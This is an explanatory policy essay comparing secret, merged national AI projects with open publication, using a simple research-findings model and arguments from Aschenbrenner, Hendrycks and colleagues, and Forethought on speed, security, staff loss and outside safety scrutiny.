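Openness could slow research by removing the reward for being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit.

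In the ideal form of openness that Gan considers, every company publishes its findings at once. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research makes everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. All of them slow to the pace set by the common rule. Secrecy preserves the reward for being first, which gives each company a reason to devote more of its computing power to research.

The 18-month figure is an assumption taken from a published scenario, and real openness falls well short of the ideal. In a war, governments would also have reasons other than profit to hurry. A merger would end the race among American companies but not the race with China, and publishing everything would not slow the American side unless China did the same. The model is most useful as a reminder that the amount of research effort depends on the rules about sharing. A closed project might well find the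 extra 20% it needs simply because its government is afraid of losing.

### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research would reduce the need for outside contributors and speed up rediscovery. In the 100-findings model, suppose they raise each team's chance of making a given finding from 20% to 50%.

| Chance that a team makes a given finding | Merged project with no outside ideas | Company that reads five open groups | One group alone | Findings that one merged project has and an equal rival lacks |
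|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 | 74 | 20 | 22 |
| 50% | 97 | 98 | 50 | 3 |

The merged project now loses almost nothing by ignoring the outside world. But secrecy gives it very little advantage over an equal rival, because each side rediscovers nearly everything the other has found. If only one side had the AI researchers, it would have 32 findings that its rival lacked, but the rival could reduce this to three by stealing the AI system and running it on enough chips. Protecting the weights of a model that does research could therefore matter more than protecting any individual method.

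This version of the model probably understates the value of outside researchers. Thousands of copies of the same AI system may all overlook the same idea, so they are less useful than thousands of independent researchers. The number of possible findings would also grow as AI improved, and laboratories would still need chips to test them. Epoch AI expects that companies with the most computing power will be able to run more AI researchers and may pull further ahead.

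Faster research would also make a short lead more valuable. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the companies need about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three months to cover the second. A rival three months behind near the end would be missing half the progress. Even at METR's measured pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a rival that needed a year to rediscover a method would get it more than three doublings late.

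### The case for a locked-down national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, predicted that American companies would develop methods worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, and that China would stay competitive mainly by stealing them. Aschenbrenner thought the methods could be kept secret because only dozens of people at a company need to know the important details of a breakthrough. He noted that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He considered academic research largely irrelevant to frontier AI, so he thought cutting it off would do little harm.

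Aschenbrenner argues that American research at 90% of its pace, with its results protected, is better than faster research that China steals immediately. The 100-findings model supports this if the alternative is total theft. With 10% less effort, the merged project's total falls from 67 findings to 63, but about 21 of those are findings that an equal rival lacks, compared with none if the rival steals everything.

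The argument depends heavily on that figure of 10%. If security rules kept the project's teams from sharing, and each team knew only 48 findings, each would know less than an enemy project with 67, however well the teams kept their secrets. Aschenbrenner's own proposals include siloing, constant monitoring and work in sealed government facilities, which could easily slow the project by more than a tenth.

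In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would take charge of the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps as a joint venture under defense contracts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He argued that private companies cannot resist a determined foreign intelligence service, and that company executives should not control such a powerful military technology.

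*How did Leopold do?*, a later review of his forecasts, finds that Chinese companies have become much more competitive since he wrote, even after accounting for distillation. It counts this somewhat in his favor, but finds little or no sign of the large Chinese state effort he feared. The improvement is also consistent with Toner's view that much of China's progress is its own. A war could lead to such a state effort, and an American national project might provoke it sooner.

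### The case against one

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage a US national project that aimed at dominance. China could bribe or threaten insiders, corrupt training runs, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centers. Satellites would easily spot a huge complex in the desert, and building it underground would take three to five times as long. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter both countries from trying to build AI that would let them dominate the other, much as nuclear weapons deterred both sides in the Cold War.

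Hendrycks and colleagues also think it implausible that an AI company could keep secrets from a superpower. The attempt could take years and would drive out many researchers. At most American AI companies, they say, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. They favor protecting weights and dangerous methods from terrorists and rogue insiders instead, which is easier.

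The warning that a project could provoke a conflict is much weaker once the two countries are at war. The argument about vulnerability is stronger, since an enemy would have fewer reasons to hold back. A merged project could share its results while keeping its chips at several sites, but it would then have more places to guard. The loss of staff would be a problem from the first day. In the model, losing one of five teams' worth of researchers would reduce a project's findings from 67 to 59.

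Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is less certain about the effect on speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The paper weighs the gain from pooled computing power against more bureaucracy, less innovation and the chance that China would speed up in response. It leans against a single project, mainly because concentrating so much power in one organization could make a coup or a dictatorship easier.

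John Wentworth, commenting on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, argued that centralization would slow progress enormously. He rejected the Manhattan Project as a counterexample because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it. He thought a closer parallel was fusion power research, where supporters of one large reactor design won most of the government money and alternatives went largely unexplored. Another commenter replied that better magnets and other materials explain the recent revival of fusion, so the difficulty of fusion may have led to centralization rather than the reverse.

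Wentworth's distinction fits AI well because several well-funded companies are already doing the work. A national project would add less than the Manhattan Project did, and it could lose the variety that comes from competition. If managers pushed the five teams toward such similar ideas that they searched like three independent groups, the project would have 49 findings instead of 67. Keeping rival teams inside the project, as Groves did with competing methods of producing bomb material, would reduce this risk.

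### Safety research and outside scrutiny

Aschenbrenner argues that secrecy would make AI safer by protecting the American lead. With a lead of one or two years, the project could pause to solve a safety problem, but with one or two months it would have to keep racing. This is a serious argument, but it assumes the project would use the time. Forethought points out that a government that created a project to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down, even with a comfortable lead.

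Safety researchers need time to learn how to control each new generation of models. In Gan's scenario, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75% at racing speed and falls to about 4% under the common rule, largely because researchers have more time to build up safety knowledge. Nobody can verify numbers like these, but if secrecy sped up frontier development and also removed outside safety researchers, the project would reach each level of capability with less knowledge of how to control it.

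Competition also gives companies some reason to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Forethought notes that a single project would lose both incentives. Outside reviewers such as METR could not easily make up for the loss, because a classified project could refuse them access.

A government could give security clearances to independent safety researchers and auditors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, already provides for safety audits. Gan notes, however, that it has no penalties and does not limit speed. Cleared auditors would catch some mistakes, but the government that wanted the project to hurry would also control their access, and other scientists could not check their conclusions.

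The project could also publish its safety methods while keeping its other research secret. This would help other countries, including the enemy, make their own models safer, which is in everyone's interest if an accident could spread across borders. But officials would often struggle to separate safety methods from other research, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

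### The frontier and the rest of the field

Under secrecy, the best AI model could advance much faster than the typical laboratory. In the 100-findings model, the merged project needs only 20% more effort to return to its peacetime level after the open groups stop publishing. An open group that had relied on the other four would need five times its previous effort to get back from 20 findings to 67. Few universities or start-ups could fund that during a war, when the state would be competing with them for chips and staff.

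Shared methods also matter more to people who cannot afford the largest models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the computing power major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, with shared progress and private techniques contributing about equally. If publication stopped, a hospital or small company that wanted a cheap model for a routine task would probably wait longer for one, even if the most advanced models, developed in secret, kept improving on schedule.

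Many small developers also build on each other's work. According to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. If open releases and papers stopped, each of these developers would have to solve more problems alone.

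The slowdown outside the project could eventually affect it too. Its new recruits would come from universities that taught methods several years out of date, so it would have to spend longer training them. AI systems that can do research might make up for the shortage of trained people, if the project had enough chips to run them.
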